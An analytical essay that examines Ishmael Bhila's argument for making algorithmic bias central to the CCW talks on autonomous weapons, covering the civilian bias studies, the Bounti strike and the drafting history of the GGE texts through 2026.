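# Ishmael Bhila's case for putting algorithmic bias at the centre of autonomous weapons talks

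## The article and the weapons talks it addresses

In *Putting algorithmic bias on top of the agenda*, published in the journal Digital War in 2024, Ishmael Bhila argues that racial, gender and other bias in algorithms should be central to the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, and that the talks have treated it as a side issue. An autonomous weapons system, once activated, uses sensors and software to select and attack targets without further human intervention. Governments have discussed such weapons in Geneva since 2014, at first informally and from 2017 in a group of experts under a United Nations treaty, and they still disagree about whether the weapons need new law. Algorithmic bias is systematic error or unfairness in a computer system's output that affects some groups more than others. Researchers have documented it in civilian software such as face recognition.

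### Researcher and campaigner

Bhila studies how smaller states take part in the weapons talks. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), for whose blog Bhila has written, describes Bhila as a doctoral researcher at Paderborn University in Germany who uses "event ethnography", which means observing diplomatic meetings in person. Paderborn gives 1 October 2024 as the start of Bhila's post as research associate, but the work behind the article began elsewhere. Bhila also held a fellowship at the University of Siegen in 2024 and 2025. Siegen lists a research post at the University of Portsmouth in 2023 and 2024 and, before that, degrees in sociology and international relations from two universities in Zimbabwe.

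Bhila also takes part in the process the article addresses, as a campaigner with Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of civil society groups that wants a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. Bhila works to bring African states into the effort. RSIL's 2023 interview *Non western thought in negotiations on killer robots* introduces Bhila as the founder of Virtual Planet Africa, an organisation for young Africans in politics and international law. Virtual Planet Africa is also a member of the coalition and has made its own submissions to United Nations bodies on military technology.

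The article's thesis is close to the coalition's own position. Stop Killer Robots holds that Black, Indigenous and other marginalised communities have suffered most from earlier indiscriminate weapons and that autonomous ones "would be no different". The article declares no conflict of interest, though Bhila openly lists the membership on the Siegen profile. This doesn't count against the argument, but it is a reason to look at which of the public documents Bhila chose to stress.

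### How the weapons work

People first give an autonomous weapon a description of its targets, such as a heat signature, a shape, a pattern of movement or, in principle, a face. Once the weapon is activated, its sensors collect data from the surroundings, its software compares the data with the description, and it fires if the match is close enough. The person who switched it on may not know exactly whom or what it will hit, or when. With an ordinary armed drone, a crew picks the target. The comparison could be biased if the software matches members of one group to the description more readily than members of another.

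States have been slow to agree even on a definition of autonomous weapons. United Nations guidance, as cited in Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), refers to systems that identify, select and engage targets without human intervention. The draft before the expert group at the end of 2025, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), uses a similar definition but begins it with a "functionally integrated combination of one or more weapons and technological components". That wording covers a networked set of parts as well as a single machine.

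Bhila concentrates on autonomous weapons that use artificial intelligence, but acknowledges that some do not, since a simple sensor threshold can also trigger an attack. Software that only recommends targets to an officer falls outside the definition of an autonomous weapon, because a human still decides whether to attack. Bhila and Ingvild Bode, of the AutoNorms research project, discussed bias in those advisory tools separately in a 2024 post for the ICRC's blog.

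### The treaty, the expert group and the veto

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons that cause excessive injury or strike indiscriminately. Conventional weapons are those that are not chemical, nuclear or biological, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW)*. The treaty's rules on weapons are in separate protocols, each covering one kind. The United Nations' *Final Document of the Fifth Review Conference* (2016) lists five protocols, which cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby-traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosives left behind after a war. A new protocol takes effect six months after twenty states have accepted it, and binds only the states that join it.

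Campaigners see the protocol on blinding lasers as the most important precedent because states wrote it before armies had fielded the weapon. In 2016 the parties noted that they knew of no confirmed use. Bhila named the protocol as the example to follow in the RSIL interview, but conceded that the production and testing of autonomous weapons had already advanced too far for a complete ban.

After three years of informal meetings, the review conference of December 2016 set up the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems, or GGE. The group is "open-ended", meaning that every state party may take part. Other states, the ICRC and civil society groups can also attend. It has met at least twice in most years since 2017 and reports to the meetings of the parties. In 2023 the parties told it to "further consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument"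 (quoted in United Nations, 2025), but left open whether the instrument would be binding. From 2024 the chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, worked through a draft known as the rolling text, which the group revised until it adopted a final report on 4 September 2026.

The CCW makes decisions by consensus, which means that a decision passes only if no state party objects, so each of the 128 parties holds a veto. The veto applies even to small matters of procedure. In 2018, when the parties planned the group's sessions for the next year, they cut the time from ten days to seven at Russia's insistence, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). A state can also block a protocol even though it would be free not to join it.

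At the review conference of November 2026, a clear majority backed a mandate to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, according to Løvold (2026) in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. Løvold writes that by Thursday evening the operative parts of the proposal were all in square brackets, which mark disputed text. The majority then made concessions through Friday night, and the "protocol" became an "instrument" with binding and non-binding parts. At about two in the morning the text on screen still included "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", to which Russia reportedly objected, but both were gone by half past three. Løvold is a sharp critic of the result, but Jurist also reports that opposition from military powers including the United States and Russia prevented a treaty mandate, although Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were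 open to negotiating a binding instrument. The GGE will instead "elaborate" an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide its legal status afterwards.

The rule has defenders. In den Bosch told a preparatory meeting in September 2026 that the convention lets states with different security outlooks and technological means deal with one another directly, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Russia called the CCW the best possible platform for the subject, and Britain called it uniquely suited to the work. A text that the main military powers have accepted may also bind the armies most likely to use the weapons, which a treaty joined only by willing states could not do. At the same meeting, Austria described the rule's drawback, saying that a few delegations had brought far-reaching changes at the last minute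 and that important paragraphs had disappeared from the text.

This affects how to read the documents that Bhila studies. Any state can submit a working paper without the agreement of others. A chair's draft reflects the chair's sense of where agreement might lie. A report of the group contains only what no delegation was willing to block. If a concern appears in many working papers but in no report, most states may well have cared about it, and one or two may have blocked it.

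### The argument in five steps

Bhila does not number the steps of the case, but it comes apart into four premises and a conclusion.

1. AI systems are biased. They take over inequalities from society, they have technical shortcomings, and they fail in fresh ways when people use them in a new setting.
2. The bias would carry over to weapons that rely on such systems. It would grow worse in places unfamiliar to the developers, above all in the Global South, the states of Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean and much of Asia and the Pacific.
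3. The Geneva talks have neglected the problem. Smaller states and civil society have raised it again and again, while what Bhila calls highly militarised states, such as the United States, Russia and the United Kingdom, have dominated the discussion and its results.
4. Ingrained bias is a graver problem than the risks on which those states dwell, among them the spread of the weapons, incidental loss of life and acquisition by terrorists.
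5. The outcome documents of the talks should therefore treat algorithmic bias in detail, and should aim to prevent it where the existing language aims only to reduce it.

Premises 1 and 2 are claims about technology, which Bhila supports with published research, mostly on civilian products such as face recognition, speech recognition and machine translation. Premise 3 is a claim about a diplomatic record, which Bhila supports with original research. Premise 4 is a comparison of risks, which Bhila supports mainly with one argument, that correcting a discriminatory algorithm takes longer than apologising for an occasional mistake.

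The argument also depends on some of these premises more than others. If premise 4 is false and bias is one serious risk among several, premises 1 to 3 would still give states a good reason to write more about bias into their documents, and only the claim that it belongs at the top of the agenda would fail. Premise 2 matters more. If bias in civilian products is weak evidence of bias in weapons, we don't know how large a problem the talks have neglected, and the case for detailed rules is much weaker.

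On premise 4, Bhila claims in the body of the article that bias poses the greater challenge to the *justifications* developers give for using the weapons. This is different from claiming that bias would kill more people. Bhila does not dismiss the rival risks, and predicted in the RSIL interview that non-state groups would certainly acquire autonomous weapons and that the weapons' spread would be as hard to regulate as that of guns.

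In the same interview, Bhila called the term "Global South" almost useless for analysing these talks because it can include Russia, China and India, which in Bhila's view join the United States and Britain in resisting regulation. This explains why the article divides the parties more by military power than by geography, although it still refers to the Global South when discussing the people whom biased weapons would endanger.

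### Method and scope

The article grew out of doctoral research and takes a postcolonial approach. Bhila treats the talks as dominated by the knowledge and interests of powerful states, and looks for concerns that this dominance pushes aside. Bhila examined 73 working papers, submissions and other proposals to the CCW from 2017 to 2023, along with delegations' statements in GGE meetings and the chairs' reports. The analysis asked when and how states raised algorithmic bias, how others reacted, whether the reports included it, and how much weight they gave it relative to other issues. Bhila also observed the session of 15 to 19 May 2023 in person, where delegations disputed how one paragraph should describe bias, and recorded who was in the room.

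This method is sound for establishing which states raised the matter, when they did so, and which wording was kept or dropped. Bhila cites the papers by number and some of the speeches by recording, so others can check the sources. The method is weaker for judging proportions. Bhila writes that the highly militarised states leave racial, ethnic and gender bias out of almost all their submissions, but does not count how many of the 73 documents mention it or describe a scheme for coding them. Another reader of the same documents could reach a different estimate of how marginal the subject was.

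Motives are even harder to establish, because much of the bargaining happens in informal consultations that leave no public record. Bhila allows that the omissions may be deliberate or unconscious. In the RSIL interview, Bhila went further and said that highly militarised states often let sessions run into the night so that small delegations, with no one to take over a shift, would drop out. An observer can see that a session ran late and that some delegations had left, but would have to infer whether anyone planned this. The 2026 review conference also ended in the early hours of the morning, and the late concessions there came from the majority that wanted a treaty.

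Diplomatic papers cannot show how a weapon would behave. Bhila relies entirely on the technical literature for that, and the article reports no test of a military system. The диplomatic papers end in 2023, before the rolling text existed, so the article does not cover how the group treated bias over the next three years.

Bhila's argument covers only weapons that target people, not those that target military objects such as tanks or radar stations. This keeps the focus on errors about race, gender and culture, but it excludes the case of a weapon built to attack vehicles that mistakes a family's truck for a military one, which may matter in practice. Bhila accepts that AI has civilian and military benefits and does not ask for a ban on its development.

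The article takes no position on whether autonomous weapons are legally or ethically permissible, but Bhila wants robust rules before anyone deploys them and regards international law as the best protection that weaker states have. The article therefore does not endorse one of the Stop Killer Robots campaign's aims, a prohibition on autonomous weapons that target people. If states obeyed such a prohibition, it would remove most of the problem Bhila describes. The argument matters most if states instead permit these weapons under conditions, since they would then have to decide what those conditions require of the software.

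## Algorithmic bias and whether it would carry over to weapons

Bhila sorts algorithmic bias by its origin, using three categories from Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum's *Bias in Computer Systems* (1996). Preexisting bias comes from institutions and attitudes in society. These shape the data and the people who build the software, and the software then reproduces the bias. Technical bias comes from limits in the technology, such as a poor sensor, too few examples of something, or the need to turn a human idea into something a computer can measure. Emergent bias arises in use, when the people or the setting differ from those the designers had in mind.

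SIPRI's *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence and Compliance with International Humanitarian Law*, published in August 2025, gives military examples of preexisting, technical and emergent bias, under slightly different names. Preexisting bias could arise if the internet holds more pictures of dark-skinned terrorists than of white ones, because software trained on those pictures may classify black people as threats more readily. Technical bias could arise in a weapon that must not attack people who surrender. Software cannot measure surrender directly, so its developers might use two arms raised above the head as a stand-in, and the weapon could then attack someone who surrenders with a different gesture. People also surrender rarely, so the training data contain few examples. Emergent bias could develop as a war goes on. The share of people with disabilities can rise from about 16% in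 peacetime to 30% during a conflict, so software trained on pre-war data would increasingly have to classify people whose movements it handles badly.

Unequal results do not prove bias on their own. *Algorithmic Bias and the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies*, a 2018 primer from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), gives the example of a warehouse that hires only people who can lift 40 kilograms. It would hire more men than women, but the test is fair if the job requires that lifting. Similarly, a weapon that hits mostly men is not necessarily biased if most of the fighters are men. A difference in errors would be a clearer sign of bias. If software mistakes civilians of one group for fighters more often than civilians of another, the makeup of the enemy force cannot justify the gap, because no civilian who stays out of the fighting is a lawful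 target.

Automation bias, the tendency of human operators to trust a machine's output too much, is a separate problem from algorithmic bias. Either can occur without the other, but they are dangerous together because an operator who trusts the software too much will approve its skewed results. With an autonomous weapon, nobody reviews each target after activation, so the damage from excessive trust would come earlier, when a commander decides that the weapon is fit for a particular place.

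### Bias over the life of a system

In *The problem of algorithmic bias in AI-based military decision support systems*, Bode and Bhila (2024) trace the three kinds of bias through four stages in the life of a system that recommends targets to officers.

Preexisting bias enters at the first stage, the data set. Someone has to label the characteristics of a terrorist suspect, and a developer could build in the assumption that any devout Muslim is an extremist. Bias can also enter when developers clean the data and throw out points they consider unimportant. At the second stage, design and development, technical bias adds to the preexisting bias. Software usually recognises a category less well if it was trained on few examples, and good examples from war are scarce. Developers can compensate, for instance by adding artificial data, but only if they look for the problem. Bode and Bhila mention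 Project Maven, a United States programme that began by labelling data for the campaign against Islamic State, and so focused on particular groups of people from the start.

Emergent bias appears in the third stage, when officers use the system. Bode and Bhila also place automation bias at this stage, because it lets biased recommendations through. They also describe a feedback loop in which a system repeatedly flags people of one gender and appearance from one neighbourhood. If nobody corrects the system and it keeps learning from its own results, it may come to treat everyone who fits that description as a threat. Review after use, the last stage, could catch such errors. If it doesn't, the biased results become data for later decisions, and people who have worked with the system may repeat its bias even when they work without it.

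Most of this also applies to autonomous weapons, which depend on data, design and review too. The main difference is in the third stage, where an officer can reject a bad recommendation but not a target that a weapon has already attacked. Bode and Bhila show how bias could enter at each stage, but they give no error rates for any military system, so their account does not show how large the effect would be.

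### What the civilian studies measured

Bhila's figures come from civilian software. The best known are from *Gender Shades* (2018), in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs, from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese service Face++, on 1,270 portraits of members of parliament from three African and three northern European countries. The programs labelled each face male or female. All three did worst on darker-skinned women, with error rates from 20.8% to 34.7%, according to the ICRC's *The impact of gender and race bias in AI*. The highest error rate for lighter-skinned men was 0.8%.

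Bhila compares error rates of 34.7% and 0.8% in a passage about misidentification, but the study tested how well programs classified people's gender, not whether they could identify individuals. Labelling a woman as a man is different from mistaking her for somebody else, which is the error that would matter if a weapon were searching for a named person. The two figures also come from different programs, since each is the highest error rate any program had for that group.

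Patrick Grother and colleagues at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology did test identification, in a 2019 study that Bhila also cites. They ran 189 algorithms on about 18 million photographs of more than 8 million people and measured how often the software mistook two different people for the same person. The rate of these false matches often differed between groups by a factor of ten to more than a hundred. With many algorithms, it was highest for West African, East African and East Asian people and lowest for Eastern Europeans. Several algorithms from Chinese developers did well on East Asian faces, which suggests that the disadvantage depends partly on whose faces are used to train the software. A few of the programs for searching large databases had no detectable gap between groups.

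Bhila's evidence on speech recognition comes from *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (2020), by Allison Koenecke and colleagues. They played interviews with 73 black and 42 white Americans to systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft. The average word error rate was 35% for black speakers and 19% for white speakers. The gap was just as large when people from both groups said identical phrases, so the software had more trouble with pronunciation than with vocabulary or grammar.

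All these results describe products that are at least six years old, and some of those products improved quickly. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini retested the three face programs for *Actionable Auditing* (2019) and found that IBM's error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen from 34.7% to about 17%, and Microsoft's from 20.8% to about 1.5%. But gaps persist in software that people still use. In December 2025 the Guardian reported that Britain's National Physical Laboratory had tested the program police use to search their national face database. At one setting, the false match rate was 0.04% for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for black people, and it was 9.9% for black women in particular. The Home Office said it had bought a replacement that showed no statistically significant bias in independent tests. Developers can evidently shrink the gap a great deal, but buyers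 can't assume that the developers of a given program have done so.

Bhila cites translation errors that could make an innocent person look like a suspect. In Ndau, a language spoken in Zimbabwe, "mukororo" means son, but Google Translate treated it as a word in Shona, the country's dominant language, and gave "thief". In 2017 Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook's software translated "good morning" in Arabic as "attack them" in Hebrew. The police could release him when they found the mistake, but nobody can undo a lethal attack. These cases are anecdotes, so they don't show how often such errors happen.

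### How an average can hide the gap

An invented example shows why it matters where a weapon is used. Suppose its software wrongly classifies 0.5% of civilians in group A as targets, and 5.5% of civilians in group B. The developer tests the weapon where group B makes up 10% of the population, but an army uses it where group B makes up 95%.

| Among 10,000 civilians | Where B is 10% | Where B is 95% |
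|---|---|---|
| False alarms in group A | 45 | 2.5 |
| False alarms in group B | 55 | 522.5 |
| Total | 100 | 525 |
| Average rate | 1% | 5.25% |

The software and its error rate for each group are the same in both places, but the change in the mix of people makes the number of false alarms more than five times as high. A developer who advertised a 1% error rate would be describing the test accurately but giving the army a badly wrong idea of what to expect. Separate error rates for A and B would have revealed the problem before anyone used the weapon.

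The example simplifies by assuming that each group's rate stays the same in the new country. Different clothing, buildings or customs could change the rates too, probably for the worse if the developers had no data from there. The elevenfold gap in the example is smaller than the one in the British police test, where the rate for black people was more than a hundred times the rate for white people. But that test involved searching for faces in a database, so its figures are weak evidence about a weapon that does something else.

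### From civilian software to weapons

UNIDIR argues most directly that the problem would carry over. It states in its primer that weapons algorithms are "not qualitatively different" from those in other systems. They too may learn from poor data and depend on assumptions, and people may use them where the designers never intended.

Military conditions could make algorithmic bias worse. Developers often work far from the battlefield and may have no access to the terrain where an army will use the weapon, or to the people there. Even a difference in soil can degrade a system's perception, according to UNIDIR. With few examples to learn from, the software has to rely more on built-in assumptions about, for example, how common fighters are in a crowd. A weapon that works on open ground may also behave quite differently in a crowded city, and commanders under pressure may be tempted to use it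 there anyway.

These figures do not carry over directly to weapons. A parliamentary portrait shows a face clearly at close range, while a weapon may use infrared images taken from high above, and its software may be designed to detect a rifle, a vehicle or a pattern of movement. Skin colour may affect infrared images much less than ordinary photographs. The face studies apply most directly to systems that recognise faces, and Bhila notes that Ukraine has used Clearview AI's software to identify enemies. The speech and translation results matter only if the weapon, or the intelligence gathering behind it, processes speech or text. Bhila imagines a robot encountering young African men wrestling and shouting for fun, and says it would be extremely likely to mistake them for combatants, but cites no test that supports this estimate.

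The people most at risk from a weapon may therefore not be the ones who fared worst in the civilian studies. Bruun and Bo (2025), in *'Constant care' must be taken to address bias in military AI*, imagine software that treats prepaid phone cards as a sign of enemy status in a place where migrant workers commonly use them. Software might likewise treat a rifle as the sign of a fighter in a community where people carry rifles to hunts or festivals. Besides mistaking civilians for threats, software can fail to detect them at all. If it was trained on few pictures of wheelchairs, it may not detect people who use them, and a system that estimates the number of civilians from phone activity will undercount people without phones.

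SIPRI developed its cases with 15 experts at a workshop in Stockholm and in five interviews. The cases are hypothetical, so they show how a weapon could fail but not how often it would. Some of the experts stressed that software is more open to bias the more it depends on judgments about human behaviour. A munition looking for fighters without uniforms would depend heavily on such judgments. Bruun and Bo consider the risk low when a weapon attacks a clearly identifiable military object in an area without civilians. Bhila's argument is about weapons that target people, so it covers the cases where the worry is strongest.

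Bode, in an article based on a presentation to the expert group in Geneva, wrote that military AI "will likely contain algorithmic biases", according to Biometric Update's *Bias in AI reflects the decisions of its makers*. That is a fair reading of the evidence, because the causes of bias are general enough to expect it in weapons that learn from data about people. But nobody can tell from tests of portraits or phone assistants how large the effect would be or which groups it would harm most.

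### The Bounti wedding strike

Bhila comes closest to a military case with a French air strike near the village of Bounti in central Mali on 3 January 2021. Bhila writes that a Reaper drone supplied wrong information and that the French army mistook wedding guests for insurgents. Elsewhere the article links the deaths to "relying on AI" to tell friend from enemy. The sources on the strike support Bhila's account of the mistake much better than the link to AI.

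United Nations investigators visited the site and interviewed at least 115 people individually. MINUSMA, the UN mission in Mali, concluded in its *Rapport sur l'incident de Bounty du 3 janvier 2021* (2021) that about a hundred civilians had gathered for a wedding celebration, along with five armed men presumed to belong to a jihadist group. It found that the strike killed at least 22 people, 19 of them civilians. France rejected this account. Its defence ministry insisted that France had hit an armed terrorist group, and objected to the UN's use of local testimony that the ministry called unverifiable. Theatrum Belli's *Frappes du 3 janvier au Mali* reproduces the ministry's statement.

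France did not mention AI in the explanation that MINUSMA quotes. More than an hour before the strike, a Reaper drone detected two people on a motorcycle, who joined about forty men in an isolated area. The French military said it identified the group from their behaviour, equipment and other intelligence, and then ordered two Mirage 2000 jets to attack. Human Rights Watch (2021) pointed out that France described an intelligence operation lasting several days but had identified this group only an hour before the strike.

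Bhila's source for the strike is an investigation by Khalil Dewan for the law firm Stoke White, *France's Shadow War in Mali* (2021). Dewan suspected a "signature strike", in which people watching through a drone choose a target by its pattern of behaviour. The investigation comes closest to AI when it quotes an unnamed source as saying that algorithms for tracking mobile phones leave a wide margin for error. Dewan also noted that a phone turned up in the debris and asked, without claiming to know, whether France had tracked one of the armed men that way. Software may have helped at some point, but none of these accounts shows that AI identified the guests as enemies.

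The strike does show how local customs can be misread, which matters to Bhila's argument. Men and women there celebrate separately, so the women and children were at nearby hamlets, preparing the meal. There was also no music or dancing. From the air, the wedding looked like a gathering of men in an area where armed groups operate. France cited the absence of women and children in defence of the strike, but MINUSMA replied that this was far from enough to show who belonged to an armed group. The evidence at Bounti points to human error, but if developers turned the same cues into a target profile, the resulting bias could lead an autonomous weapon to repeat the mistake wherever people celebrate this way.

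### Secrecy and the lack of tests

Critics complain that nobody has shown bias in a real weapon, and supporters of Bhila's position reply that armies keep the necessary information secret. Bode and Bhila write that there is no transparency about military data sets. France's conduct after the Bounti strike is an example of wider military secrecy. It shared none of its evidence on the target with the UN investigators, and told Dewan that it could not disclose its methods for reasons of operational security. Human Rights Watch noted in March 2021 that the drone's images from shortly before the strike were classified and that parliament had not demanded a review of them. A year later, according to Bellingcat's *France Targeted 'Terrorists' with a US-Made Bomb in Mali* (2022), the armed forces still declined to comment further.

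Battlefield evidence that a weapon mistakenly kills civilians of one group more often than others would also require many deaths and reliable information about who the dead were. Such information is rarely available in war, according to the ICRC post. UNIDIR similarly warns that bias from poor training data can stay hidden until it has done a lot of harm. Bhila calls it tragic to discover bias in a weapon through experience when research could have found it first.

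This is a good reason not to demand casualties as evidence before writing rules, but it is not evidence that any particular weapon is biased, because secrecy would hide good test results as well as bad ones. Armies could test the software before combat by running it, unconnected to a weapon, on recordings of civilians from the places where they expect to fight, and comparing the false alarms for each group. Bruun and Bo warn that collecting more data about local people could mean more surveillance and less privacy. The test would also miss some of the ways war changes how people live and move. But only the armies and their suppliers can run it on the real software, so it is reasonable to ask them for the results before they use the weapon.

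## How the Geneva talks have treated bias

Bhila's claim that the talks have neglected bias is well supported by what the states agreed, but less so on the question of who kept the subject out. The expert group mentioned bias in its 2019 and 2023 reports, but only briefly and in general terms. A passage about racial and gender discrimination was dropped from a draft in 2019. In 2023 several delegations asked for explicit wording on race, gender and other characteristics, but did not get it.

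### 2017 to 2021

In a paper submitted to the group's first meeting, in 2017, the United States argued that prohibitions should target "intentional wrongdoing". It described unintended consequences as "mere accidents or equipment malfunctions" that do not violate the law of war. Bhila concludes that under this logic nobody would be responsible for an unintentionally racist weapon.

The passages Bhila cites are about accidents in general, so they do not support the conclusion on their own. An error nobody could have expected may well be an accident. But if tests have shown that the software mistakes civilians of one group for fighters far more often than it does other civilians, the next such mistake is foreseeable, and a commander who ignores the tests can hardly call it a malfunction. Bhila's worry is more convincing for armies that never run the tests, because they could keep describing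 a pattern of errors as a series of accidents.

In a 2018 submission, the ICRC mentioned bias as one of several possible causes of unpredictable and unreliable operation, which treats it as a technical fault, like a bad sensor. Other delegations later treated it as a form of discrimination. The group has been much more willing to write about bias as a technical fault than as discrimination.

The legal scholar Thompson Chengeta, whom Bhila quotes, recounts that a draft of the 2019 report from the Geneva talks included a paragraph on how autonomous armed drones could worsen social injustices such as racial and gender discrimination. According to Chengeta, no state contested the paragraph in the discussion, but it was missing from the version that delegations received later that evening. South Africa and Canada asked why, but the paragraph stayed out. The final report kept a reference to "possible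 bias in the datasets" as a matter that needed further clarification.

Chengeta does not identify who wanted the paragraph removed. The account is still good evidence for Bhila's case, because it describes how a reference to discrimination was removed from a specific text without anyone publicly arguing against the reference. In 2020 the chair's summary went no further than passing references to "unintended engagements", meaning attacks on people or objects that nobody meant to hit.

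In September 2021 ten delegations set out the discrimination argument in a joint paper. They were Argentina, Costa Rica, Ecuador, El Salvador, Panama, Peru, Uruguay, Palestine, the Philippines and Sierra Leone. They argued that "weapon systems are not neutral", because the data behind them can "perpetuate or amplify social biases, including gender and racial bias". They added that this affects compliance with international law, and so treated discrimination as a legal matter as well as a moral one. Seven of the ten also helped to write the draft "Protocol VI", which would have made addressing such bias a duty.

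Some other delegations treated bias only as a technical problem. The Holy See warned in December 2021 that weapons able to learn might misidentify targets because of some unidentified bias. Pakistan wrote in 2023 that growing autonomy worsens the "already known problems of data bias and unpredictability". In its own proposal of March 2023, Palestine came closer to the joint paper, arguing that using coded data to target people would probably "entrench bias and discrimination through flawed profiling of human characteristics".

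### The dispute of May 2023

On 17 May 2023 the group discussed the part of its draft report on human-machine interaction. Paragraph 27 briefly mentioned automation bias and "unintended bias". The Philippines said that bias would affect people of colour, minorities and other vulnerable groups, and asked the group to "spell out the risks arising from possible racial and gender bias". Canada wanted to expand the idea of unintended bias with words such as "ethnicity, gender, age, and disability". Costa Rica, Panama and Mexico supported them. Mexico also asked for measures to prevent algorithmic bias, rather than only mitigate it as in the draft.

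The draft released the next day did not mention race. The group adopted its final report at the end of the session. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report* (2023) highlights the report's statement that states must comply with international law throughout the life of these weapons. The group's report also encouraged measures to "reduce automation bias in system operators" and to "reduce unintended bias in artificial intelligence capabilities".

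Bhila's claim that the report ignored all the calls to recognise the problem goes too far. The report did recognise bias, and it distinguished bias in the software from excessive trust by its operators. But it did not include the list of groups at risk or the aim of prevention that the five delegations had sought.

If the report had listed ethnicity, gender, age and disability, developers would have found it much harder to justify leaving out separate error rates for them. Without the list, a developer can try to "reduce unintended bias" by improving the data in general and then report one average error rate, which may hide a large gap between groups. The word "unintended" also leaves out deliberate bias, such as a developer's decision to treat every man of fighting age as a likely combatant. Canada covered this case a year later, when it told the UN Secretary-General that it was concerned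 about "unintended or intended biases".

Bhila does not report that any delegation spoke against the proposals. One may have objected in private, or the chair, Flávio Soares Damico of Brazil, may have judged that the stronger wording would not get consensus. The public record does not establish which happened, so although the stronger wording was removed during the process, the episode does not show that a particular military power removed it.

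### Whether the military powers leave bias out

Bhila writes that highly militarised states omit racial, ethnic and gender bias from almost all their submissions and concentrate on other risks. For those other risks, Bhila cites one paragraph of a 2022 paper by Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Britain and the United States. The paragraph shows which risks the six states listed there, but not what is missing from everything else they submitted, or from the submissions of Russia, which did not sign the paper.

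The United States had also accepted some language on bias outside the Geneva talks. In February 2023 it launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a non-binding text under which states should take steps to minimise "unintended bias" in military AI. The expert group used the same phrase three months later. It may not have taken the phrase from the declaration, but the United States was evidently willing to discuss bias as a general fault. Bhila's claim is easier to defend if it is limited to the naming of race, ethnicity and gender.

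Even then, Canada does not fit, because it co-wrote the 2022 paper with the United States and Britain but had questioned the deletion in 2019 and asked for the fullest list of characteristics in 2023. Australia, which Bhila names among the highly militarised states, wrote in 2024 that autonomous weapons using AI may raise issues of unintended bias "concerning race, gender or other characteristics". This came after the period Bhila studied, so it does not contradict Bhila's reading of the earlier papers, but it does suggest that a state's military strength does not reliably predict whether it will mention race.

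### A count of the 2024 submissions

An article in the Chicago Journal of International Law counts states' positions on autonomous weapons, which Bhila's article does not. In 2024 the UN Secretary-General collected governments' views on these weapons at the request of the General Assembly. The study coded 45 state submissions on seven questions, including whether each state called for human control, wanted a new treaty or mentioned bias.

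Bias was the least mentioned of the issues counted in the study. Only 15 of the 45 states (33%) mentioned it, while 89% stressed human control and 89% raised ethical concerns. The count included any reference to algorithmic, racial, gender-based or data-driven bias, so fewer than 15 states may have specifically named race or gender.

Two-thirds of these governments left bias out of their submissions, which supports Bhila's view that it is a marginal subject. But this weakens the explanation that powerful states made it so, because each government wrote its submission on its own and needed nobody's consent. Bhila also writes that calls for a binding treaty from smaller states, researchers and civil society have always included a call to recognise algorithmic bias. According to the study, 67% of the states, or about 30, wanted a binding treaty. Even if all 15 states that mentioned bias were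 among them, about 15 others asked for a treaty without mentioning it.

Many of the states the study quotes on bias are wealthy and Western, including Australia, Austria, Canada, Germany, Ireland, Luxembourg and New Zealand. Ireland warned that systems might misrecognise women of colour more often and classify civilian men as combatants because of men's traditional role in war. Fiji pointed to policing and criminal sentencing as evidence that algorithms already harm marginalised groups disproportionately. Argentina asked states to avoid developing algorithmic biases.

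The count is a limited measure of how the Geneva talks have treated bias. The submissions went to the Secretary-General in New York, and 45 states are fewer than a quarter of the UN's members. A state that didn't mention bias in a short paper may still care about it.

### Bias in the rolling text

The rolling text mentioned bias early on. In *The issue of bias*, a paper for the campaign group Encode Justice, Colijn and Podar (2024) noted that the September 2024 version covered unwanted bias in data sets and unwanted automation bias. They objected that this left out other kinds of bias. Good data would not help, for example, if the developers had chosen a misleading sign of hostility for the software to look for.

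The chair then revised the text many times. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2025) lists six full or partial versions and sets of suggestions between November 2024 and September 2025. Acheson's *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (2026) reports that the chair's latest changes replaced "detect, correct or mitigate" with "prevent and mitigate" and removed a reference to AI models. Some observers at the January 2026 consultation wanted the bias wording tied more closely to humanitarian law.

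In the December 2025 version of its draft text, the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems asked states to "prevent and mitigate" unintended bias "as much as possible", including bias that arises in data sets. In a separate point, it asked them to do the same for automation bias. States "should" take both measures before deploying a weapon and throughout its life, "in addition to their legal obligations", so the drafters did not present them as legal duties. The text did not mention race, gender or any other characteristic.

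The draft now included prevention, which Mexico had asked for in 2023, but qualified it with "as much as possible". It still lacked the list of characteristics that Canada had wanted. At the March 2026 session, the Stop Killer Robots campaign favoured the term "algorithmic bias" in its statement, *Box IV* (2026), and warned that states can mitigate bias but not eliminate it.

### The last week of the expert group

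The reference to AI models was back by the group's final session. Delegations debated the bias paragraph on 2 September 2026, and the automatic transcripts record several attempts to change it. The main proposals differed as follows.

| Position | Force | Aim | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chair's draft | "should" | prevent and mitigate | "as much as possible" |
| United States | "should" | mitigate | only bias that may increase the risk to civilians or civilian objects |
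| Ukraine | "must" | prevent and mitigate | "as much as possible" |
| Peru and Panama | "should" | prevent and mitigate | "to the extent feasible" |

According to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the United States objected that the paragraph was unrelated to international humanitarian law. It considered "prevent" redundant with "mitigate", and "as much as possible" unwarranted because states have little practice in this area so far. It also proposed adding "other technological components" to data sets and AI models, which widened the range of places where bias could arise, although its version covered fewer kinds of bias.

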